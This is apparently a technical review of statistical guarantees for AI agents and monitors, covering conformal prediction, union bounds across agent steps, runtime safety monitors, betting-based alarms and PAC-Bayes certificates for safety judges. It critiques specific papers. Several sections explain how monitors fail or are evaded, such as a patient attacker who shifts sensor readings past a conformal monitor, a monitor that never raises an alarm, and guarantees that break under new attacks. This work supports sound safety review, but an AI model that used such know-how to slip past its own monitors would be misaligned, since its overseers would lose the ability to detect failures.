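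Next, the team should list everything that has changed since calibration, including the model version, prompt, temperature, number format and any program that splits or merges the text. If anything has changed, they should label a fresh sample and count the misses. With a 90% target and 300 fresh cases, we expect 30 misses if the guarantee still holds. Two standard deviations is about 12 misses if the calibration set had 1,000 cases, but about 21 if it had 99. So 45 misses would be a warning sign with the larger calibration set but not with the smaller one.

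The paper should report the average size of the sets, how many contain every label, and how many are empty. Smaller sets can come with lower coverage. In one of Doula and Mühlhäuser's tests, the average set for Qwen2.5-1.5B shrank from 1.88 labels with matched settings to 1.17 with the worst mismatch, while coverage fell from 91.5% to 79.7%.

Finally, coverage should be reported by group, with the groups chosen before anyone saw the results. Cases can usefully be grouped, for example, by correct label, user type, prediction set size, and whether someone was attacking the system. Results for small groups need confidence limits. If a group has 50 test cases and no misses, its miss rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence.

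## Extending a per-step guarantee to a whole run

A conformal guarantee usually covers one prediction at a time. An agent may make dozens of predictions in a run, and a single bad one can ruin the run. To bound the failure rate of whole runs, a team can bound the failure rate of each step and add up the bounds. This sum, called the union bound, is valid no matter how the failures are related. Alternatively, the team can treat each run as one data point and calibrate or test on complete runs.

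If the team has merely assumed the per-step failure rates, the total is an assumption too. Saying that at most 5% of runs contain a failure because each of 20 steps fails at most 0.25% of the time only restates what was assumed. If the team measured the rates, the total is evidence, but it can be surprisingly weak. Suppose a team records 1,000 independent runs of 20 steps and no step ever fails. If it counts runs, the rule of three puts the share of runs with a failure at no more than 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If it instead adds up confidence limits for the 20 steps, any of those limits could be wrong, so to keep 95% confidence overall it sets delta, the chance that a limit is wrong, to 0.25% for each. The limit for each step is then 0.6%, so the same data give a total of 12%.

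A reviewer of any theorem about whole runs can ask where the proof uses evidence about whole runs. That evidence might be a calibration set of complete runs, a count of failed runs, or a measurement of how often two steps fail in the same run. Without it, the bound is either a sum of per-step rates or a smaller figure that relies on an assumption such as independence.

### Twenty steps and a 5% budget

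Suppose an agent takes 20 steps per run and each step has a conformal score. A run fails if any step's score is above its threshold. The goal is for at most 5% of runs to fail.

The union bound gives each of the 20 steps a budget of 5%/20, or 0.25%. With n calibration runs, a conformal threshold is finite only if n + 1 is at least 1/alpha. Here 1/alpha is 1/0.0025, or 400, so the team needs at least 399 runs. Pooling the 400 scores from 20 runs is not a substitute, because the rank argument needs all the scores to be exchangeable with the new one, and scores from the same run tend to be related.

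The other method reduces each calibration run to its largest score. A new run stays within a common threshold at every step exactly when its largest score does, so this is ordinary conformal prediction with alpha = 5%. It needs n + 1 to be at least 20, so the minimum is only 19 runs. With 19 runs, though, one in every 20 calibration sets will let more than 14% of new runs fail. With 399 runs, the failure rate has a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point across calibration sets.

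The union bound also wastes much of the budget when step failures coincide. If every step fails exactly 0.25% of the time, the average run has 0.05 failed steps, so

share of runs that fail = 0.05 / average number of failed steps in a failing run.

If no run has more than one failed step, 5% of runs fail. If failures are independent, 4.9% of runs fail. If a failing run has five failed steps on average, 1% do, and if all 20 steps always fail together, 0.25% do. The 5% guarantee holds in every case, but when failures coincide, the thresholds are higher than necessary, which makes the prediction sets larger. Calibrating on the largest score keeps the failure rate close to 5% however the failures are related.

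A common threshold makes sense only if the scores are comparable across steps. If a robot's predictions of a pedestrian's position are typically off by 0.1 metres at step 1 and 2 metres at step 20, the late steps will determine the threshold, which will be uselessly wide for the early steps. The team can fix this by dividing each score by the typical error at that step, estimated from separate runs.

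### Robots among pedestrians

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, used the union bound in planning a robot's path through a crowd. A neural network predicts each pedestrian's position at every future step. Conformal calibration puts a circle around each prediction, and the planner keeps the robot out of the circles. The method calibrates on the largest error among the pedestrians at each step, then adds up the failure rates across steps.

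One of their experiments used 20 steps and a 5% budget, as in the example above, and 2,000 simulated calibration runs. In 498 of 500 new runs, every pedestrian stayed inside the predicted circles at every step. The observed failure rate was 0.4%, with an exact 95% upper limit of 1.3%, so the union bound was very loose. Failures at different steps probably occurred in the same runs, since a pedestrian who turns unexpectedly at step 3 is likely to be outside the predicted circles for the rest of the run.

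This theorem has content because the per-step rates come from calibration on real scores. It assumes that the robot's movements don't affect the pedestrians. Lindemann and colleagues think this is approximately true of a cautious car, but acknowledge that a robot that comes too close may change how people walk.

In their second experiment, with a simulated car at a junction, the theorem doesn't guarantee the intended 5% limit on failures. A run had 60 steps, but they had only 1,500 calibration runs, so they divided the 5% budget by 30 instead of 60, which adds up to 10% over the whole run. They also used the smallest circle from any point in the run for predictions a given time ahead, and they let the planner relax the safety constraint when it could find no plan that met it. The theorem doesn't cover either change. The car broke the constraint in 1 of 100 test runs, which gives an exact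 95% upper limit of 4.7% on the failure rate. This test result is evidence for the 5% figure in this simulator.

### Calibrating a pipeline on its largest score

*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) applies the largest-score method to pipelines of language models. Its example pipeline finds the names in a sentence, links each name to an entry in a knowledge base, and assigns it a type, such as person or organisation. The calibration scores come from complete passes through the pipeline, so the theorem isn't a restatement, even though its proof is a few lines long.

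A test with up to six synthetic stages shows why some such method is needed. When Kotte calibrated each stage separately at 90%, only about 53% of cases were covered at all six, which is close to 0.9⁶.

The main experiment is less convincing. With a 90% target, 1,000 calibration sentences and 500 test sentences, the largest-score method covered all three stages 96.4% of the time, compared with 93.4% for the union bound and 86.5% for separate calibration. Kotte presents the highest figure as the best. But the advantage of calibrating on whole runs is that coverage should be close to the target, and under the paper's theorem it should be at most 90.1%. That limit requires scores without ties, a condition the paper omits. Ties are a likely explanation for the excess coverage, because coverage was also 96.4% with a 95% target and didn't vary across five resamplings.

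With an 80% target, coverage was only 76.6%, possibly because the calibration and test sentences are not exchangeable. For the first stage alone, with a 95% target, coverage on the test set was 90.6%. When Kotte pooled the two sets and split them at random 200 times, coverage averaged 95.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. The paper rightly treats the random-split result as evidence that the code is correct. But coverage on the real split is more than three standard deviations below that average, which suggests that exchangeability, the theorem's main premise, may not hold.

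The scores are a more serious problem. In the theorem, each stage's score measures how badly the correct answer fits. In the experiment, as the paper defines them, the scores depend only on how confident the model is in its top choice. "Covered" then means that the model was about as confident as usual, so a model that was confidently wrong about every sentence would pass. A team using the method can avoid this by scoring the correct answer at every stage.

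Whole-run calibration needs every stage's scores on the same examples, and it doesn't show which stage the uncertainty comes from. *Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling* addresses the second limitation by splitting a two-stage model's overall error into a part for each stage.

### Stages that nobody can recalibrate together

The stages of a pipeline may come from different vendors, or the logs may record only whether each stage passed. Li uses the two-stage network security system described earlier to study what a team can still prove in these cases.

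Under Li's Theorem 1, if the steps in a chain have failure rates of at most α₁ to αₖ, the share of runs with a failure is at most α₁ + … + αₖ. The proof applies Boole's inequality (the union bound) to rates that the definition of the chain assumes. The theorem covers conformal prediction and many other methods only because it takes their failure rates as given. A second part gives a slightly smaller bound if each step's rate also holds among runs where all earlier steps succeeded. As Li points out, ordinary conformal prediction doesn't guarantee this condition, and the experiments don't check it.

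Several of the later results have content. With two steps, the share of runs that fail equals the sum of the two failure rates minus the overlap, which is the share of runs in which both steps fail. Li shows that with three or more steps, summing the failure rates and subtracting the overlap for every pair gives a lower bound on the risk, so it can't support a safety claim. For example, if three steps each fail in 5% of runs, always together, the failure rates sum to 15% and so do the three overlaps. The formula then gives a risk of zero, although 5% of runs fail.

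A valid version subtracts the overlaps for only some of the pairs, chosen to link all the steps together without forming a loop. Three steps need two pairs, so the bound is 15% − 10% = 5%, which is correct. The bound holds because, as steps are added one at a time, each new step adds at most the runs in which it fails and the step it is linked to does not. For three steps, this is the best upper bound that individual and pairwise rates can give. The true risk may still be well below it, since pairwise rates don't determine the risk of the whole run.

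### How large an audit has to be

Li also calculates how many test runs a team needs before measuring overlap helps. To prove that two steps ever fail together, the test must include at least one run where they do. If they fail together in a fraction q of runs, the team needs about 3/q runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen, and no valid method can use far fewer. For the 12 combinations of dataset and model in the experiments, this came to between 102 and 2,966 runs.

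Proving that the failure rate is below a target can take many runs, because the number needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the true rate and the target. If the true rate is 9% and the target is 10%, the exact binomial upper limit needs roughly 9,000 runs to have a 95% chance of falling below the target.

In Li's experiments, adding up the calibrated rates gave a bound of 10%. Li then audited the whole system by counting the runs in which either stage failed. With 397 test runs on one dataset and 109 on the other, the average upper limit on the failure rate was 12.4%, worse than the 10% bound. With 3,500 and 1,376 runs, it fell to 8.6%, which is 13.7% lower than that bound. However, only 7 of the 12 combinations had a limit below 10%, and 6 of those were on the same dataset. The audit limit is also a stronger kind of claim than the 10% bound, because it concerns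 the system a team has actually calibrated, while the 10% is an average over possible calibration sets.

The alternative for modular systems puts separate confidence limits on the two failure rates and their overlap. It improved on 10% by only 0.6%, because the uncertainty in the three limits adds up. There is little reason to use it with two stages, because a team that can log how often both stages failed in the same run can also count the runs where either failed. The modular method should be more useful for longer chains that a team has tested only in pairs, but Li didn't test any real system with more than two stages.

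None of these bounds holds after a large change in the data. Li took first-stage classifiers calibrated on one dataset and ran them on traffic from the other. In all 12 tests, the prediction set missed the correct label for every one of 2,000 samples. In one direction of transfer, Gemma-2 9B still ranked the correct label first 78% of the time, but its confidence was too low to clear the threshold set on the calibration data. When the first stage fails on every run, the whole system does too, whatever the sum of the calibrated rates. An operator could still see a clear warning sign without labels, because 96% to 100% of the prediction sets were empty.

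### Four bounds for a three-layer agent

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that safe agents need three separately certified layers. Their example is a care-home robot that visits residents and brings them water. The user layer checks its plan against instructions and policy, the operational layer checks that conditions are ones the robot is certified for, and the functional layer controls its movements. They assume that the layers succeed 95%, 90% and 92% of the time, and give four formulas for the chance that all three do:

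| Formula | Value in the example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| B1: the sum of the three success rates, minus 2 | 77.0% | Each layer's success rate |
| B2: B1 plus the rates at which each pair of layers fails together | 83.0% | Runs that record two layers at a time |
| B3: 1 minus the chance that any layer fails | 82.6% | Runs that record all three layers |
| B4: the product of each layer's success rate among runs where the earlier layers succeeded | 85.7% | Runs that record each layer after the earlier ones have succeeded |

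B1 is the union bound in another form. B3 and B4 are identities that hold for any three events, so they would be just as true of three copies of the same filter. None of the four formulas provides evidence about whole runs until somebody measures the joint or conditional rates, which Bensalem and colleagues haven't done. They chose illustrative rates with published tests of other systems in mind, and describe the formulas as "a principled certification target rather than deployable certificates".

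The paper presents B2 as a lower bound on safety, but it is an upper bound because it subtracts every pairwise overlap from the risk. In the paper's own figures, B2 is 83.0%, which is above the exact value of 82.6% from B3. The error can be much larger. If each pair of layers failed together in 5% of runs, B2 would be 92%, even though the operational layer alone succeeds only 90% of the time. With the paper's overlaps of 2%, subtracting only two of the three gives a valid lower bound of 81%.

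B3 and B4 are both exact, so they should agree, but they differ by 3 percentage points. This is because they use rates that no single system could have. B4 uses a 94% success rate for the operational layer in runs where the user layer succeeds. The operational layer therefore fails in 6% of those runs, or 5.7% of all runs. Since it fails in 10% of all runs, both layers must fail in the remaining 4.3%, but B2 and B3 use 2% for that rate.

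B4 could still be useful once someone has measurements. A team could test the first two layers cheaply on many plans and run the expensive physical-robot tests only on plans that pass both. If the team can test the complete system, though, it doesn't need any of the formulas. If 165 of 200 independent runs are safe, the exact 95% lower limit on the chance of a safe run is about 77%. This matches the value of B1 in the example and requires no assumptions about the individual layers.

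## Checking guarantees for monitors that run over time

A monitor watches an agent or machine while it works and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. It can fail by raising an alarm during a safe run or by staying silent during an unsafe one. Many theorems about monitors bound only false alarms, so a reviewer should first check which error the theorem covers.

A monitor that ignores the agent and raises an alarm in a random 5% of runs meets a 5% false-alarm guarantee exactly, but it misses 95% of unsafe runs. A carefully calibrated monitor does no better if its score is unrelated to safety.

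False alarms are easier to bound because safe runs are plentiful. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) show in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* how to bound missed detections as well, by calibrating the alarm threshold on unsafe outputs. A 5% limit needs at least 19 unsafe outputs, and future failures must be exchangeable with them, so the bound doesn't cover a new kind of attack. As of July 2026, they knew of no existing monitoring tool for language models that guaranteed its missed-detection rate. By November, *Learn then Bet* (2026) had proved bounds on both errors for monitors of AI agents. Like a bound on false alarms, a bound on missed detections is empty by itself, because a monitor that raises an alarm in every run never misses a failure.

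Two monitors with the same false-alarm rate can differ greatly in how many errors they catch. Schirmer and colleagues monitored a small language model, Mistral-7B, as it solved mathematics problems. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, a monitor that used a separate model to check each step caught over 90% of the wrong solutions. A monitor that used Mistral's own confidence caught about half, and random alarms would have caught about 30%.

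### A monitor that meets its guarantee by doing nothing

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes a monitor for an AI agent that schedules engine maintenance. A neural network uses sensor readings to predict how many cycles an engine has left. That number can't rise, and it falls by at most one with each cycle of use. If a prediction departs too far from what the engine's recent history allows, the monitor refers the decision to a human.

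When nobody is attacking, the theorem limits the expected share of an engine's sensor windows that the monitor refers. The proof treats each engine's whole history as one data point. The bound holds even if the neural network is inaccurate, though Arunkumar and colleagues say that the monitor then detects less.

Their results on 100 simulated engines show how little the bound says about detection. In the attack below, an idealised attacker shifts the readings a little at a time until a healthy engine seems to need immediate maintenance:

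| Permitted referral rate | Clean windows referred | Healthy windows where the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 3.0% | 86.8% |
| 10% | 6.4% | 84.0% |
| 20% | 16.5% | 77.5% |

A 1% limit needs 99 engine histories for calibration, but only 50 were available. The method therefore sets an infinite threshold, and the monitor meets its guarantee by never referring anything, so it stops no attacks.

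The table is for a monitor that compares each prediction with the previous five. When the monitor used the previous 30 instead, with a 5% limit, the same patient attacker succeeded on 63.8% of healthy windows, but an attacker who could alter only one window succeeded on 4.6%. The guarantee is the same in both cases, so a detection rate means little unless the paper describes the attacker.

The choice of calibration unit also matters for monitors that run over time. When Arunkumar and colleagues calibrated the five-prediction monitor on individual windows, it referred 14.0% of clean windows against a target of 5%. A referred prediction doesn't enter the engine's history, so the monitor checks the next prediction against older data, and one referral can lead to more. Calibrating on whole histories reduced the figure to 3.4%. An attacker can also force referrals. One attack did so on 96.1% of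 decisions, which doesn't violate the theorem because it covers only clean data.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Split conformal prediction needs exchangeable data, but the data a monitor sees often drift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by adjusting the failure level after every prediction:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here α is the target error rate, α_t is the level used at step t, and γ is a step size. The value of err_t is 1 if the prediction set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises it by 0.0005, which makes the next set smaller.

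Adding up the updates for steps 1 to T cancels all the levels in between and leaves

number of misses − αT = (α_1 − α_{T+1}) / γ.

The level can't go far outside the range from 0 to 1. When it is below 0, the set contains every answer and can't miss, so the level rises. When it is above 1, the set is empty and always misses, so the level falls. The right-hand side is therefore bounded, and dividing by T shows that the average error approaches α. The argument assumes nothing about the data, so it holds even if an adversary chose them.

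If the level starts at 0.1, the formula lets the number of misses exceed 10% of the steps by at most 21, or fall short by at most 181, however long the process runs. It therefore guarantees an average miss rate within one percentage point of the target only after 18,100 steps. For daily stock prices, one of Gibbs and Candès's examples, that is about 72 years of trading.

The misses can also come all at once. Suppose the method has 1,800 hits in a row, which raise the level from 0.1 to 1, and then 200 misses in a row, which bring it back to 0.1. The average error over the 2,000 steps is exactly 10%. This could happen when an attack follows a long quiet period.

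### The right average from a useless rule

A rule that returns every possible answer on nine steps out of ten, and none on the tenth, misses exactly 10% of the time on any data. It is the counterpart, for monitors that run over time, of the uninformative method that Barber and colleagues describe. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) point out in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* that a guarantee on long-run average coverage doesn't exclude such rules, and prove that one of them can match the target coverage exactly.

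A stronger target is to keep the probability that the set contains the right answer, given everything seen so far, close to 90% at every step. The useless rule misses this target by 10 percentage points on nine steps and by 90 points on the tenth, so its average gap stays at 18 points. Liang and colleagues give a method that recalibrates whenever recent coverage looks wrong. If the distribution changes abruptly N times over T steps and the score function comes from separate data, the method's average gap shrinks roughly in proportion to √((N + 1)/T), and no method can do much better.

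This result allows the distribution to drift but assumes that the data points are independent. An attacker who reacts to the monitor's earlier outputs breaks that assumption. A small gap doesn't make the sets informative, so the paper must also report their size.

A tighter bound on the long-run average can even make a method worse. Suppose the data are i.i.d. and a perfectly calibrated method misses each answer with probability 10%. After a million steps, its number of misses has a standard deviation of 300. With adaptive conformal inference and the settings above, the number of misses never exceeds its target by more than 21. To stay within that limit, the method has to compensate for past luck, so after a run of hits it shrinks its sets, which makes a miss more likely.

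Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, work out when this trade-off is unavoidable. If the permitted gap between average coverage and the target after T steps shrinks no faster than 1/√T, a method can meet the limit on every data sequence and still improve as fast as split conformal prediction on i.i.d. data. Any tighter limit makes coverage at individual steps worse than this. Adaptive conformal inference with a fixed step size is at the strict extreme, and its coverage keeps fluctuating even when the data distribution never changes.

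### When one failure is too many

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies the method to simulated cars. A learned function rates the safety of each state. When the next action appears to lead to a state with too low a rating, a filter switches from the driving policy to a learned backup policy. Adaptive conformal inference sets the margin for error.

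In the long run, the next state's rating falls below the predicted lower bound on at most a fraction α of steps. Huriot and colleagues call this "a soft safety guarantee rather than a hard safety guarantee". One experiment used α = 0.2, which allows the rating to fall below the bound on about 120 steps of a 600-step run, plus an extra allowance for early errors.

The cars did much better than that in tests, and these tests are better evidence of safety than the theorem. The filter had no violations in the 16 runs under training conditions. With random disturbances to speed and steering, it averaged 2.4 unsafe steps per run, compared with 3.4 for a filter with a fixed threshold. In a harder environment with α = 0.1, it averaged 19.9 unsafe steps out of 1,000, compared with 140.1 for the fixed threshold, but it reached fewer goals (0.80 per run, compared with 1.16).

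Like the theorem, though, they use the learned function to define what counts as unsafe, so a dangerous state that the function rates as safe isn't recorded as a violation. The backup policy has no safety guarantee of its own. Huriot and colleagues also confuse joint and conditional rates, as in CORA. They conclude that at least 1 − α of the steps *under the driving policy* meet the safety constraint, but their theorem averages over all steps. With α = 0.2, the theorem allows the driving policy to control 200 steps out of 1,000 and violate the constraint on every one.

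An average error rate is a reasonable target when errors do little harm and can be corrected, such as unnecessary referrals to a human, but not when a single failure is irreversible, such as a fatal crash or a leaked password. If each step independently has a 1% chance of error, a 600-step run has a 0.24% chance of finishing without one. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts after misses, which doesn't help if the first one is fatal, and it becomes less conservative after every success. For irreversible failures, the reviewer should look for a bound on the chance of any failure during the whole run or deployment.

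### Labels that arrive late

The update rule depends on whether each prediction was right, but a human reviewer may take a day to determine that. El Halabi and Brandt (2026) show in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* that a delay of τ steps splits the process into τ separate sequences. With a delay of five steps, the level at step 6 depends on the result of step 1, the level at step 7 on the result of step 2, and so on.

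Each sequence has its own allowance for extra misses, so with the settings above the total is 21τ. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and labels arrive a day late, the bound allows 210,000 misses on top of the usual 10%. It would hold for the first 23 days even if every prediction were a miss.

How much a delay matters depends on how quickly conditions change. To account for this, El Halabi and Brandt use the ratio of the delay to the time over which past errors remain informative. In one of their simulated series, the correlation between errors is 0.95 for neighbouring steps but only 0.13 for steps 40 apart, so feedback that arrives 40 steps late is of little use. The ratio explained performance well for series of that type, but less well when the size of the errors varied over time or the system switched between regimes.

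They also report the worst error rate in any window of 100 or 250 steps, which reveals clusters of errors that the overall average hides. In the example with 1,800 hits and 200 misses, the worst 100-step window is all misses. Reviewers can ask for this number in any paper that reports a long-run average.

The theorem assumes that every label arrives eventually. If an agent leaks a file and nobody ever finds out, the team will probably record a success, and the monitor will become slightly more permissive.

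### Bounds that hold however often someone looks

An ordinary confidence limit is valid for a number of trials fixed in advance. Suppose a team wants to show with 95% confidence that a filter misses fewer than 1% of harmful messages. It could do so with no misses in 299 trials, at most one in 473, or at most two in 628. If the true miss rate is exactly 1%, the filter has at most a 5% chance of wrongly passing each of these tests. But if the team starts with the first test and extends it to the second and then the third whenever the filter fails, the chance of wrongly passing rises to 9.3%, and if the team never stops extending the test, the filter will eventually pass.

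A monitor that checks its evidence after every step has the same problem. The usual solution is to treat the evidence as a series of bets against the claim that the system is working properly. The monitor starts with $1 and may choose each bet using only what it has already seen. The odds are set so that, if the claim is true, the monitor's expected money never rises. By Ville's inequality, the chance that its money *ever* reaches 1/α dollars is then at most α.

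For α = 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when its money reaches $20. If it then stops betting, every false alarm leaves it with at least $20. Its expected money is still at most $1, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, even if nobody decides in advance when to look.

To test the claim that a filter misses at most 1% of harmful messages, for example, the monitor could multiply a running score by 10.9 after each miss and by 0.9 after each catch. At a miss rate of 1%, the expected multiplier is 0.01 × 10.9 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 1. Two misses in the first 18 harmful messages would trigger an alarm.

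*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses such bets to check a safety certificate while a system runs. The certificate is a learned function of the system's state, and its safety argument requires that the function's expected value never rises. The monitor bets that this value will rise. An alarm is evidence that the certificate no longer fits the system, not a prediction that the system is about to become unsafe.

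The theorem bounds the probability of a false alarm separately for each episode, so at α = 5%, a thousand episodes with a valid certificate could produce about 50 false alarms. The theorem also doesn't guarantee detection, since a monitor that never bets keeps its $1 and never raises an alarm, which meets the bound.

These bounds, like the continuously valid certificate in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, still depend on assumptions. One monitor that Schirmer and colleagues tested bets according to how much more likely the observed scores are in a bad run than in a good one. That ratio has to be estimated from data, and with Mistral the monitor exceeded false-alarm limits of 5% and 10%. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) bounds the chance of ever certifying a setting before it becomes safe. The proof assumes that once a setting becomes safe, it stays safe for the rest of the period, which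 would be false if attackers found a new method halfway through.

The quantity in the bound may also differ from the one users care about. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) uses bets to decide when a language model has reasoned long enough to answer. It limits the chance of stopping when the monitored signal has no real trend, "not the probability that an early commit yields a wrong answer". For a strict limit on wrong answers, the paper recommends adding a separate calibration step.

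## Checking PAC and PAC-Bayes bounds

Conformal thresholds and exact binomial limits need data that was not used in training. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound does not, because it limits a model's true error using its error on the training examples. With probability at least 1 − delta over the random draw of the training sample, the true error exceeds the training error by at most a stated margin. "Probably" refers to delta and "approximately" to the margin.

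A model can memorise its training examples, so a low training error proves little by itself. The main thing to check is how the bound accounts for someone choosing the model after seeing the data.

### Paying for the choice of model

Suppose a team fixes a model and then draws n independent examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the true error exceeds the measured error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this bound equal to delta gives a margin of ε = √(ln(1/delta) / (2n)). For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.2 percentage points.

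This margin is too small for a model that training picked because it did well on the same examples, since a few out of millions of useless models will do well on them by luck. The solution is to give each model that training could have picked its own share of delta and apply the union bound.

Each model's share depends on its description, a string of bits from which a fixed program can rebuild the model. No description may be the beginning of another. A model whose description has L bits gets the share delta × 2^(−L). If you flip a fair coin until the flips spell out a description, the chance of getting a given L-bit description is 2^(−L). The flips can spell out only one description, so these chances add up to at most 1, and the shares add up to at most delta.

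Putting each model's share into Hoeffding's formula in place of delta gives

true error ≤ measured error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/delta)) / (2n)).

With probability at least 1 − delta, the bound holds for every model at once, so it doesn't matter how training picked one. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, a 1,000-bit model has a margin of about 0.19. Above about 28,850 bits, the margin exceeds 1 and the bound is vacuous.

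The union bound matters more here than in a proof that adds up assumed failure rates across an agent's steps. Suppose the labels are coin flips and a model has memorised all 10,000 of them. Its training error is zero and its true error is 50%. Using the margin for a model fixed in advance would wrongly certify an error of at most 1.2%. But describing 10,000 random labels takes about 10,000 bits, so the union bound widens the margin to 59 percentage points, and the resulting bound correctly allows for the 50% error.

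The team must fix the coding scheme before seeing the data. Otherwise it could give a one-bit description to whichever model it preferred and get almost any margin it wanted.

PAC-Bayes bounds generalise this idea. The team chooses a "prior", a probability distribution over models, before seeing the data, and training produces a second distribution, the "posterior". The margin contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior is from the prior, in place of L ln 2. If the posterior puts all its weight on one model with prior probability 2^(−L), the divergence is L ln 2 again. When the posterior covers many models, the standard bound applies to a system that draws a new model from it for every prediction. A reviewer should check that the deployed system does this.

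### From vacuous bounds to useful ones

For a long time, these bounds were useless for neural networks. A network with a million 32-bit parameters takes 32 million bits to write down directly. With 60,000 training examples, the formula gives an upper bound of about 1,360% on its error. Bounds based on other measures of complexity can be even larger. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) calculates a bound of about 4 × 10²¹ percent, based on the size of the weights, for an image classifier with a test error of 5.84%.

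Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained non-vacuous bounds for small image classifiers in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds*. They trained a distribution over networks to make the PAC-Bayes bound small, instead of training a network as usual and calculating the bound afterwards.

Later work limited what training could change. Kim, Gouk and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable*, combined seven existing versions of an 88-million-parameter image model and learned only how much weight to give each. With 100 labelled examples of handwritten digits, one such method had a test error of 13.5% and a certified error bound of 36.0%. Random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time, so this bound has some content.

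"Non-vacuous" in these papers usually means only that the limit on the error rate is below 100%. Kim and colleagues also certified a language model, Mistral-7B, on a set of yes/no questions about following directions. The limit was 58.4%, which is higher than the 50% error rate expected from random guessing.

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found much shorter descriptions of language models. At each step of their method, a "student" model generates many candidate batches of text, and a "teacher" model trained on real text picks the one the student learns from. Anyone with the starting student and the random seed can regenerate the candidates, so the description only has to record the teacher's picks, which takes few bits when the two models nearly agree. Producing the description would usually take far too long, but the theorem requires only its length, which Qiu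 and colleagues calculated from the differences between the models.

The bounds improve as models grow. With 2 billion characters of web text, the certified loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character as the model grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct next character. A loss of 1.38 nats corresponds to a typical probability of 25%, compared with about 1% for guessing evenly among the 96 characters. A falling upper limit doesn't by itself prove that the true loss falls, but the measured test loss fell too.

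The theorem covers a smoothed version of the student, not the teacher or an ordinary model. It bounds the average loss when each character of the training text is redrawn from the same source, given the original text before it, but not the loss on new documents.

### A bound that a lookup table would pass

Most of these bounds apply to a compressed or randomised model, but engineers would like one for the network they deploy. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, report bounds for 30 unmodified image classifiers with up to 645 million parameters. They divide the space of images into 200 regions and calculate a margin from the number of training images in each.

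In the results for the simplest division, the margin is 36.65 percentage points for all 30 networks, because nothing in its formula depends on the network. The same margin would apply to a lookup table that stores all 1.28 million training images with their labels and gives a wrong answer for any other image. The table's training error is zero, so the theorem would bound its true error at 36.65%, even though the table is wrong on practically every new image.

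The theorem therefore can't be right for models that depend on the training data, although its statement includes them. The error is in the step of the proof that averages over the models training might produce. For each model, this step treats the training images as an ordinary random sample. But once we know which model training produced, we also know something about the images it learned from, and in the case of the lookup table we know all of them.

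The argument could still work for a network fixed before anyone drew the sample, but Hoeffding's inequality would then give a margin of only 0.1 points. The lookup table is a quick test for any bound that uses training error. If the table would get a good certificate, the bound doesn't account for choosing the model using the sample.

### What the harder bound adds to a test set

If a team tests one model on 1,000 fresh labelled examples, Hoeffding's margin at 95% confidence is 3.9 percentage points, however large the model is. The exact binomial limit on the error rate is smaller when errors are rare, and with no errors it is 0.3%. If the team tests 100 models and keeps the best, the union bound raises Hoeffding's margin to only 6.2 points.

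Bazinet and colleagues have a sound way to certify an unmodified network, and their results show how hard a test set is to beat. They train a simpler model that is easier to certify. Whenever the original network is wrong, either the simpler model is wrong too or the two disagree, so

error of the network ≤ error of the simpler model + rate of disagreement.

The method is attractive when labels are expensive, because measuring disagreement doesn't require them. For the image classifier with a test error of 5.84%, certifying the simpler model by compression gave a limit of 35.1%, and certifying it with PAC-Bayes gave 28.1%. The best result, 17.4%, came from a test-set bound, with the simpler model trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest. Testing the original network directly would have given a tighter limit. An error of 5.84% on 10,000 labelled images gives an exact limit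 of about 6.4% at the same 99% confidence.

Complexity bounds are more useful when labelled data are scarce, because the same examples can be used for both training and certification. Kim and colleagues usually got lower upper bounds on error this way than by training on half of a small dataset and testing on the other half.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) makes the same case for safety judges, which are language models that label another model's responses as safe or unsafe. The researchers start with an existing judge and train an adaptor, a small set of extra numbers that adjusts the judge's behaviour. The original judge predates the certification sample, so only the adaptor counts towards the description length. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the smallest adaptor has 32 numbers of 2 bits each and a shared 16-bit scale, for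 a total of 80 bits. With 792 examples, the simple formula above would give a margin of 19 points.

These are the results for that model at 95% confidence:

| Benchmark | Training examples | Test error, ordinary adaptor | Test error, tiny adaptor | Certified limit, tiny adaptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 11.2% | 14.3% | 38.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0% | 13.4% | 25.9% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 10.6% | 17.6% | 23.5% |
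| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0% | 18.2% | 20.0% |

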